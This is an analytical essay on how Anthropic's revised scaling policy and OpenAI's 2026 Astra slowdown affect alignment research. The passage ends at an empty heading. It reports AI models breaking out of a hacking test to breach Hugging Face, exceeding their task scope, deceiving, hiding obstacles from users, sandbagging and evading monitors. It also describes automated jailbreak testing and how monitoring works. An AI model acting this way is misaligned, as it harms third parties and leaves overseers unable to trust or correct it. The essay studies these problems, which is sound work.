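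According to GovAI, Anthropic's policy used to begin with strict future protections, which the company could relax if competitors did not match them. Since the 2026 revision, it begins with weaker ones, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. GovAI prefers this to a commitment that the company would not keep, and notes that Anthropic has not weakened any protection already in place. But it worries that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and it objects that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

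Critics who replied to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* were harsher. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had described the RSP on more than a dozen occasions as a binding commitment, unlike any vaguer assurances about not advancing AI capabilities. He called the rewrite "a meaningful breaking of a promise".

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the remark Habryka quoted had answered a narrower complaint, that the policy did not specify when Anthropic would pause. The policy did specify this, and Anthropic has since changed it. Hubinger added that RSPs had always depended on leading to regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely, so the new version relied on transparency instead. Habryka was not satisfied, and compared Anthropic to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and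 shares them.

Another commenter said that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its protections, not remove the if-then commitments, and that some had made career decisions because of those commitments. The commenter also objected to removing the threat of a pause as a remedy for biased risk assessments. Without that threat, a company may be less tempted to understate danger in its reports, but it is also free to release a dangerous model.

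Karnofsky replied that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change fundamentally. He had seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom, and did not think that feeling pressure meant the company's governance had failed. But he accepted that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

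Anthropic's defenders can reasonably argue that the policy's text allowed the revision, because the company had always reserved the right to make changes. But critics have the better argument about what people were entitled to believe, since Anthropic called the policy a public commitment and, by Habryka's account, its employees described it as binding.

The effect on incentives is similar either way, because Anthropic changed a condition that it did not expect to meet. It had made smaller changes before. In October 2024, it turned a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own into a checkpoint that led only to more testing and faster preparation. In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, it excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its security standard covered. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the weapons risk came mainly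 from large numbers of people using an unguarded one. These may have been good decisions, but a manager who has watched several such revisions has less reason to fund years of research to meet a distant condition.

Anthropic has since shown that it will sometimes hold a model back without a rule that forces it to. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wants time to develop new protections. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published the same day, Amodei (2026) still calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable but argues that developers need to slow down. The delay weakens the claim that only a binding commitment could make Anthropic wait.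 It is hard to tell whether the delay rewards alignment research, because being "satisfied" with progress could mean many things.

### How the Roadmap's goals turned out

Anthropic's (2026) Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Because the same company set them all under the same rules, comparing them is a small natural test of how well public targets suit different kinds of safety work. The table leaves out later versions of the goals and two policy goals added in October.

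| Goal | Area | Original target | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | Security | 1 April 2026 | Completed; the projects' later goals broadly achieved by 30 September |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | Safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March; no further goal |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | Policy | 1 July 2026 | Completed by 8 July; two new goals |
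| Uphold Claude's constitution | Alignment | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October; no replacement |
| Find jailbreaks better than the bug bounty does | Safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Investigate attacks automatically | Safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Record and monitor AI development inside the company | Several areas | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Make many improvements to ordinary security | Security | 1 July 2027 | Still open |

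The goal of finding jailbreaks shows what a public target can achieve under favourable conditions. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records the original wording of 19 February. The company wanted an internal method for testing its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that would match or exceed the combined ability of its bug bounty participants. It had only "moderate confidence" of success because this was a research problem and progress might be hard to predict.

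Staff built an automated system and compared it with the bounties Anthropic ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. On the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic declared the goal complete almost three months early.

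This is an impressive result, though Anthropic designed the test and judged the outcome itself. The comparison covered only biological weapons, while the goal also mentioned chemical ones. The system found better ways past the production classifiers than any bounty hunter had, which helps Anthropic only if staff can fix the weaknesses before an attacker with similar automation finds them.

The alignment goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", dated from the same day in February and listed practices without setting a single result to achieve. Anthropic would keep the public constitution consistent with the one it used in training, and check a representative sample of its training data and rewards for serious conflicts with it. It would also assess its models' alignment regularly, using interpretability to add to the evidence from behavioural tests. Finally, it would "thoroughly red-team"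 its arguments that the models were aligned, probably by testing its methods on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

By October Anthropic had done most of this. The constitution was public and up to date, although in July the company had changed the 90-day deadline for updating it to run from the deployment of a model trained on the new text, not from the internal change. Automated assessments measured every assessed model against the constitution. Interpretability had become an important part of the assessments, and all recent system cards (the documents Anthropic publishes about its models' abilities and safety) included interpretability evidence.

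Two parts went less well. Anthropic tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but "not as extensively as we had intended". Its check of the training data found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so staff stopped running it routinely. A recent rerun also found nothing. This is mildly reassuring, but the check was designed to catch serious conflicts that Claude could detect, so it could have missed subtler problems.

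On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form" and said it would spend more time considering which goals are most effective for alignment. It promised to publish more of its thinking. In the meantime, it committed only to keeping the public constitution up to date. In late November, alignment was the only one of the Roadmap's four areas without a dated goal of its own.

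### Why the alignment goal ended differently

The simplest explanation is that it is harder to set a target for alignment. In the bug bounty, the red-teaming staff had a human opponent and a score to beat. Alignment research has no similar opponent, and people can disagree about whether somebody has tested an argument "thoroughly".

But Anthropic's forecasts do not suggest that it expected the alignment goal to be harder than the red-teaming goal. It had moderate confidence in the red-teaming goal, high confidence in most of the alignment assessments, and moderate confidence in the rest of the alignment goal. Researchers can also score some alignment work. Bowman's trial audit of the saboteur models had a clear right answer, and a company could set a target for how often its auditors succeed at harder versions of that audit.

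Anthropic abandoned its old standards partly because nobody there knew how to protect the weights against the strongest states. Its new security goals still committed it to starting one to three exploratory projects, each of which should produce a working answer to the project's main open questions within six months. One became a prototype of the company's systems under extreme security, which staff used to measure how much productivity fell. Another produced a tool that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of model weights.

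Those projects did not go entirely to plan. In May, Anthropic moved one deadline from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on ordinary security, which it thought would reduce risk more. Staff also prioritized other work over physical security, so the prototype did not focus on it. Still, the projects show that a company can set a public goal for research with an uncertain outcome by promising to attempt it and report what it learns. Anthropic could have done the same for fundamental alignment research, so the difficulty of specifying results does not fully explain why it had no such goal.

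The retired goal may have been a poor one. In February, Anthropic said its practices were "already fairly similar" to much of what it was promising. The goal was mainly to do existing work more consistently, so it was probably not ambitious enough by Karnofsky's criteria. Dropping it after finding part of it redundant could be a sensible use of the flexibility he wanted. This explanation fits Anthropic's stated reason better than a loss of interest in alignment does.

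There is also good evidence that the work continues without a public target. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report is more than 60 pages long. In the Roadmap, Anthropic still expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027. The goal of monitoring AI development inside the company is partly meant to catch misbehaving models. Anthropic has also dropped a goal before while expanding the work behind it. In May, it decided not to set a new goal on data retention because it had begun a major project on the subject and thought other internal processes would provide enough pressure.

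Anthropic did not say that other processes are also enough for alignment. If they are, the Roadmap adds little for alignment research, but if they are not, alignment research has lost the kind of public target that Anthropic credits with getting the classifiers built. The company has not published staff numbers or budgets for the two goals, so it is unclear whether anyone moved from one kind of work to the other.

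Completing the goal would not have done much for fundamental alignment research. Anthropic's long-term aim was for Claude to violate its constitution "in ways that Claude itself could detect" only rarely, or only under explicit jailbreaks. An overseer less capable than the model will have the most trouble with violations that nobody can detect, and no goal on the Roadmap has covered those.

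## OpenAI's 2026 slowdown and the demand for evidence of alignment

Anthropic rewrote its policy before any Claude model reached the thresholds whose requirements it could not meet. OpenAI had less warning when it found in August 2026 that one of its models might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, at which its framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. The company had already stopped part of its training after a security breach, and in late September it cancelled the release of another model because of poor results on alignment tests. These months are therefore a good period in which to check whether tripwires create demand for alignment research.

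### From July to November

OpenAI's difficulties started below the Critical level. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model, trained for long tasks, that the company had begun using internally on a small scale. The model failed in ways that the pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, worked on the model's alignment and added monitoring that follows a task from beginning to end. It then restored limited access.

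By early August, OpenAI was also dealing with a serious breach. Staff had been testing how well some of its models could hack, with safeguards reduced to show the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past their controls and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, writes that the model responsible was trying to complete a task.

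OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives.

Astra, the model that might have reached Critical, was not involved in the breach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding about Astra on 7 August, one day after staff reached it. A model is at Critical if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

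| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI reports that it paused internal access to a long-running model |
| By early August | The Hugging Face incident; OpenAI stops risky research runs |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra is at Critical, and pauses Astra work that lacks stricter security |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses the two-week pause in reinforcement learning; its largest planned run is still on hold |
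| 28 August | The large run restarts |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra comes out |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra, and publishes guidelines on safety cases for training |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol come out |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes an account of how it manages risk from training to release |

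凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports another pause in late September, when OpenAI stopped training its newest models as reports accumulated of AI agents getting into sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more inclined to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task (Jackson, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026).

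### Why OpenAI stopped

The Hugging Face incident caused the two-week pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company used the time to harden its training infrastructure, and lists isolation, network controls, wider monitoring and stronger alignment training. The Critical threshold cannot have required this response, since Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level and the breach involved other models. Below Critical, the framework focuses on protections for release and large-scale internal use.

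OpenAI's retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. The models did their damage during an internal capability test, of the kind that a tripwire regime depends on, with those safeguards turned down. The framework had therefore helped protect public releases, while the research environment had weaker protection than it needed. The neglected work here was ordinary containment, rather than the alignment research that critics usually worry tripwires neglect. Karnofsky similarly thought that Anthropic had neglected ordinary security.

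The threshold itself accounts for much of Astra's delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the slower development to the Preparedness Framework. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI acted before it knew whether the model had crossed the threshold. It required its strictest security for all work on Astra and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. However, the delay was short, and OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first announcement. The framework calls for a halt at Critical until OpenAI has written a standard for the safeguards, but the company continued work that met the new controls. It announced in the same post that it had designated Astra Critical and that it judged the safeguards good enough.

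The cyber threshold was written mainly with hackers in mind, but it also created a demand for alignment, which critics would not have predicted. OpenAI decided that a model at Critical could cause severe harm through a malicious user or through its own misaligned actions, and that safeguards had to cover both. The reasoning is hard to dispute, because a model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous whether a user or the model itself chooses the target. The framework would have let OpenAI meet much of the demand for alignment with monitoring and restricted access, but OpenAI said it wanted a very high standard of alignment, with monitoring as a second layer.

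The reason the largest training run stayed on hold is less clear. On 18 August OpenAI said it was doing smaller runs first to check the models' behaviour, validate its safeguards and get more evidence of alignment. Two weeks later it attributed the same delay to the need for higher standards of safety and security in the training environment, and said the run had restarted once the new requirements were in place. Alignment evidence may have been one of those requirements, but the later explanation is mostly about the training environment.

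*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios took this as a signal that Astra was showing signs of misalignment. But OpenAI rated Astra as its best-aligned model to date in its own tests, published in September.

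The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is clearer, because OpenAI gave the model's alignment results as the reason. The framework may have contributed by making OpenAI consider misaligned actions at Critical, but it doesn't set an alignment score for release. OpenAI could have argued that its monitors would catch whatever the model did wrong. Instead it canceled the release, based largely on standards it had set for itself outside the framework. This is the best evidence from either company that alignment can decide whether a model is released.

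Jackson gives the company credit for this but objects that a private company should not make the decision. The objection also matters for incentives, because a research manager can plan around a rule that will still apply next year much more easily than around a judgement that the leadership might make differently when a competitor is ahead.

### What the slowdown paid for

The announcements from August and early September describe the following work, sorted by kind.

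| Kind of work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Security and containment | Stronger sandboxes for untrusted code; risky workloads cut off from the internet; fewer shared services and standing privileges; encryption of saved copies of the model |
| Monitoring of the models | Detectors on the model's internal activity, with automated investigators behind them; monitoring extended to customers' use of Astra with tools |
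| Deployment safeguards | Training to refuse harmful hacking requests; stricter limits for high-risk accounts; more red-teaming |
| Capability evaluation | A new test built from recent software flaws, because models might have seen the answers to the old one; assessments by experts |
| Applied alignment work | Better reward models; honesty training; training against exploiting weak graders; an alignment test that a model must pass before internal use |
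| Fundamental alignment research | A promise to keep investing "aggressively" in alignment research and to publish more of it |

Most of the detail concerns containment and monitoring. OpenAI says its research environments took substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Engineers had to review the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. They also designed the network so that an attacker, or a model, that took over a single service still could not reach the internet.

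In the new monitoring system, small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which review the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole course of the task. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

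OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. Anthropic's first practical classifiers needed a similar share before its researchers found a design that needed far less. OpenAI's monitors may become more efficient too, and the company now has a strong commercial reason to fund the research that would make this happen.

The applied alignment work deals with what training rewards. During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores a model's attempts at a task. If cheating scores highly, the model learns to cheat, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI says it improved its reward models so that they detect unsafe behaviour in more kinds of task, and trained models to be more honest about their actions and abilities.

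These changes probably account for only part of Astra's good results. OpenAI attributes the model's alignment to "several long-running alignment workstreams", which began with changes to pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. That work must have started well before August. Although the slowdown increased the demand for evidence of alignment, much of the alignment itself came from research OpenAI was already funding.

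A pause in training can also free people for safety work, because those who would have been scaling up the next model have less to do. The critics instead treat the number of people available for this work as fixed. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety. Alignment research may still have suffered for a while, since the security rules stopped alignment experiments along with everything else. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment workloads into the new environments first, which would have shortened the interruption.

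The slowdown does not appear to have led to any fundamental research, although OpenAI identified a need for such research in its safety summary for Astra.

### A better-behaved model that is harder to read

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports large improvements over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

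OpenAI also based a test on the Hugging Face incident. It took the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation that had led to the breach and put tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure, so that a model could attack those instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. Another test recorded what a model did when an automatic reviewer blocked one of its actions. It could look for a safer alternative, stop, or try to get around the refusal, which Astra never did.

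How much a result of zero proves depends on the number of tests. If a model misbehaves in none of n independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After a hundred clean tests, the rate could still be about 3%, which would mean about 30,000 cases of misbehaviour in every million tasks. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

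OpenAI's other findings make that assumption less reliable. Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and it is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that overall Astra breaks security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

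Astra behaved better in tests, but one of the main ways of checking its behaviour got worse. A release gate that counts violations records only the improvement. While preparing the model for release, OpenAI concluded that the findings show the importance of auditing methods that do not depend on written reasoning, which amounts to a call for interpretability or something like it. But this gap in auditing did not stop Astra's release, so the pressure to close it was weaker than the pressure to build sandboxes.

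### Evidence for continuing a training run

The 28 September guidelines would apply the gate earlier, before a large reinforcement learning run may continue. OpenAI wants developers to write structured safety documentation for every such run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes them harder to write for AI than for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

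卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, summarises what the documentation should cover:

- **Alignment training.** Staff and software review the training data and adjust the graders. AI agents look for faulty tasks that would let a model score well by cheating. Researchers also track whether the model notices that it is in a test and changes its behaviour.
- **Containment.** Engineers secure both the sandbox and the infrastructure that runs it, and red-teamers attack them continuously. Records of what the models did must be tamper-proof.
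- **Monitoring.** The monitors should catch the known kinds of misalignment. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected training stops automatically.

A member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must reply. The document goes to several senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

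The dissent report resembles METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, but OpenAI's dissenter is an employee, who could get information more easily than METR did but would find it harder to embarrass the company. The guidelines also give auditors and the board's safety committee access so they can check the argument.

Under these guidelines, evidence of alignment mostly concerns how the model was made, but it also covers how the model behaves in tests. A team would show that its data were clean, that its graders did not reward cheating, and that the model was not adjusting its behaviour to suit the test. This is better than behavioural tests alone, although Anthropic's similar checks on Mythos Preview could not find every kind of misalignment. The three parts of the document can also compensate for one another, so a team with weak evidence of alignment might persuade the reviewers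 by pointing to a very strong sandbox.

OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, relies even more on containment in the early stages. It lists sandbox containment for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment for public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), models train without an internet connection. If monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. For research workloads, staff can also order a halt that stops a model's output within 35 seconds.

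The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. In August, people had half an hour just to decide whether an alert was false. A fast stop limits the damage only once somebody has caught the model, so it doesn't help if the model's actions look harmless.

Testing alignment after training makes some sense, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it, and strong safeguards make it safer to study a model that turns out badly. But a company that trusts its safeguards has less immediate need to understand the model. The September guidelines call for more evidence of alignment during training than the three-stage account suggests, and they are more likely to create an incentive for alignment research. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are already slowing its releases.

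### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after confirming that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model is also rated Critical for cyberattacks, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that it reached the High level for speeding up AI research. OpenAI's framework requires only security controls at that level.

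OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this problem "blocker deception" and has a section on it.

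Someone who asks a model to analyse twelve months of sales, and gets a confident report based on eleven because a file was missing, may make a bad decision without ever learning why. In a safety evaluation, the same omission could make a model look safer than it is.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. The change was quick and helps Codex users, but the model still has the tendency, which may reappear when a developer builds another product without such instructions.

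The system card, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gave more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

More awareness of tests makes an unchanged score harder to interpret. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and misbehaves at a rate m when it does not. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

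(1 − r)m.

If a model recognises half of its tests, behaves well in those, and misbehaves in 2% of all its tests, its true rate of misbehaviour is 4%. If its successor recognises 80% of the tests and also scores 2%, the true rate is 10%. Misbehaviour in ordinary use has become two and a half times as common, with no change in the score.

These numbers are invented, and the assumption behind them is extreme, because a model can notice a test and still behave as it otherwise would. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tries to separate noticing from acting. It uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the model, and "oversight gaming" for cases in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. Only oversight gaming makes the score misleading. But OpenAI currently detects both from the model's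 written reasoning, and Astra's has become less revealing. Anthropic needed interpretability tools to find that Mythos Preview had suspected it was being tested without writing it down.

A model that behaves about as well as GPT-6 Astra but is more capable could pose a greater risk, as Mythos Preview did for Anthropic. Comparing a new model with the last released one helps guard against backsliding. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI is willing to enforce some standard, but not how well aligned a model must be at a given level of capability.

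### Fixing the behaviour or finding the cause

A release gate rewards any work that gets the next model through it. Researchers who face a model that deceives its users can train against the deception they have seen, or find out why the model learned to deceive. If both approaches produce a passing score, the gate rewards them equally, which gives researchers a reason to choose the quicker one.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that patching a behaviour takes 10 units of effort at every release, while a project to find its cause takes 60 units and has an even chance of success. If the project succeeds, nobody needs to patch that behaviour again, so the expected saving is 5 units per release. With a release every two months, the project would take two years to save as much effort as it used. A company whose models change so quickly may doubt that this year's causes will still matter by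 then. If patches keep failing, though, a gate probably makes understanding the cause more valuable, because each failed patch adds to the effort spent without it.

GPT-6.1 Astra looks like such a failure. On 1 September OpenAI reported that it had focused especially on keeping Astra within its authorised scope, and that the model stayed within scope far better than its predecessor. By the end of the month, the next version had failed partly because it went beyond its scope. The new version may have been trained differently, or it may have been more capable and so more likely to exceed its scope. Either way, the improvement did not carry over reliably. That is what one would expect if researchers had found training that produced good behaviour without fully understanding why it worked.

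Developers still have good reasons to fix measured behaviour. A model that attacks other companies' systems does harm whether or not anyone can explain why it does so, and doctors have long used treatments that worked for reasons nobody knew. The Hugging Face test was also a sensible response to a real failure. But developers will now train and select models with that failure in mind, so later models' success on the test will be weaker evidence of how they behave in situations nobody has thought to test.

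Researchers can partly correct for this by keeping some tests out of training and writing new ones after the model is finished. If a narrow patch passes a fresh test 40% of the time and a true fix passes it 95% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds of a true fix over a patch by about 2.4. Both almost always pass the original test, so a pass there doesn't help researchers tell which one they have found. A gate that relied on fresh tests would give researchers more reason to look for causes, though a model that recognises tests in general could still defeat it.

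Of OpenAI's proposals, the September guidelines most directly reward understanding misalignment. According to 卜, researchers should run experiments to find the root cause of a serious case. An ablation removes one ingredient of the training to see whether the behaviour still develops. Resampling has the model continue from the same point many times, which helps to show what triggers the behaviour. Employees can ask for the original records and for samples from the misaligned model, and the company should publish its conclusions once the investigation ends. 凤凰网 adds that staff should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they can undo its influence.

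This work lies between applied and fundamental research. An ablation can show that a particular set of tasks taught a model to deceive, which helps with the next model if its training is similar. But somebody has to notice the deception first, so the ablation won't explain how to recognise misbehaviour in a system that can hide it from its overseers. How strongly the guidelines reward this work will depend on the conditions for resuming training. If the leaders with a veto insist on an explanation first, finding the cause becomes the quickest way to restart an expensive run, but if they accept a better sandbox and a clean test score, the investigation can continue less urgently while the next model trains.

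## Where safety researchers' effort has gone

If tripwires draw people away from alignment research, the change should appear in what safety researchers publish and whom companies hire. Companies have not published yearly figures for how many of their employees do each kind of safety work, which would be the most useful evidence, so outsiders have counted papers, staff and job openings instead. These counts suggest that alignment research has grown since the first tripwires, but they cannot show how much it would have grown without tripwires.

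### What researchers publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, was about better ways to train models on human feedback. Another 19 were about interpretability, ten about robustness, which includes resistance to jailbreaks, and nine about safety evaluations. Anthropic published its first RSP more than halfway through this period and activated ASL-3 ten months after the period ended, so the count mostly describes companies before tripwires constrained them much.

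A newer count covers the whole field. A language model sorted all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and classed 2,328 as AI safety. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS. The table groups the topics in both counts by the kind of work they most resemble.

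| Kind of work | Company papers, January 2022 to July 2024 | Conference papers, 2019 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | 59 (74%) | 1,353 (58%) |
| Resistance to attack and misuse | 12 (15%) | 783 (34%) |
| Evaluation | 9 (11%) | 55 (2%) |
| Other | 0 | 137 (6%) |

Different people wrote the papers in each column, so the difference between the columns is not a trend. Most of the conference papers come from researchers with no tie to a known safety organisation or funder, and few of these researchers are bound by any tripwire. Changes over time within the conference papers are more informative. Robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023, the year of the first RSP. If tripwires had moved the whole field towards safeguards, the shift would probably have been towards robustness.

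Companies may still differ from the field. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. They found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only four papers in the full set dealt with moderation and filtering. The researchers think companies neglect the safety of products already in use, which is almost the opposite of the critics' complaint about tripwires.

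This result is weaker evidence against the critics than it seems. Strauss and colleagues count fine-tuning on human feedback as alignment, much of which is applied work that also improves products. Their data also end two months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. Most importantly, companies have good reasons not to publish work on safeguards. Delaney and colleagues thought robustness research especially likely to stay private, because a published defence can help attackers get past it. A company that moved many people from alignment to safeguards could therefore appear, from its papers, to have cut safety research in general.

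Evaluation has the same problem. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 34 papers on capability evaluations, 13 on tests of autonomy, and only six on evaluations for weapons of mass destruction. Companies repeatedly test new models for weapons risks, but they publish much of that work only in their own reports, often without details, or not at all.

Paper counts also treat very different amounts of work as equal. The first paper on Anthropic's classifiers, which had more than forty authors, counts the same as a short interpretability note by two people. *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a post about the 2024 mapping, calls counting papers "crude" because it ignores their quality. Citation counts are not much more reliable. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data lacked Ouyang and colleagues' paper on training models with human feedback, which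 had 13,000 citations.

Finke's *How much of AI labs research is safety* used a simpler measure, the share of each company's publications that are about safety. Finke had a language model classify the titles of 86 Anthropic posts, 59 OpenAI posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Anthropic's share fell clearly over time, while the other two companies' shares seemed to rise. A reader pointed out that the count missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where much of its alignment research appears. Another objected that companies publish little of their work on making frontier models more capable, so nobody can work out safety's true share from public documents. The measure also puts classifiers and alignment research in the same category, so even a perfect version would not test the critics' argument.

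### Staff, vacancies and money

Public estimates put the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety at about 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025. The 2025 figure is based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles, published work and some guesswork, and it includes organisations that the 2022 figure left out. For past years, the 2025 estimate uses each organisation's current number of staff for every year since its founding. It therefore wouldn't show whether a company had moved half its alignment team to classifiers.

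Job openings show more clearly what companies want next. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) found 32 openings at Anthropic in July for people to prevent misuse, with pay in the mid to upper $200,000s. The company sought analysts who knew about explosives, nuclear weapons, cybercrime and financial scams. It said it already employed hundreds of people dedicated to safety. OpenAI was hiring a researcher on biological and chemical risks for a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000.

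Few explosives specialists would otherwise be doing interpretability research, so many of these jobs probably take nobody from alignment. Some would also exist without a tripwire. For example, no threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns financial scams, but a company whose product helps scammers has obvious reasons to stop them. Job postings also don't show transfers inside the company, where displacement would be easiest to miss.

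Other Anthropic jobs overlap more with alignment research. In 2026, Anthropic advertised for research engineers to join Safeguards Labs, a new team that develops safety methods and tries them on a small part of the company's traffic. Someone who can set a research agenda and build new kinds of safety tools could plausibly do alignment research instead.

OpenAI's best-known loss of alignment staff came in May 2024, before most of the events in this history, when its Superalignment team broke up. The team had been set up to work on controlling AI much more capable than people. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, went to Anthropic to continue the same kind of research, so his move reduced OpenAI's alignment staff but left the field's total almost unchanged. By 2025 OpenAI had several teams working on alignment, interpretability and robustness, and was planning another on misalignment.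 However, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* found no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment agenda.

Funding figures are even less useful. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research* uses total AI safety spending as an upper limit on alignment spending, since alignment is only part of safety. That is correct, but the limit would stay the same if a company moved $10 million from alignment to classifiers.

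Outside funders can also fill gaps that companies leave. Delaney and colleagues named three areas that companies had little reason to pursue: risks from interactions between AI systems, deliberately misaligned models built for study, and new kinds of AI that would be safe by design. They thought regulators could not readily require research on the last because it was so speculative. This supports the critics' point that it is easier to write a condition requiring a classifier than one requiring a research breakthrough.

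### What a fair comparison would need

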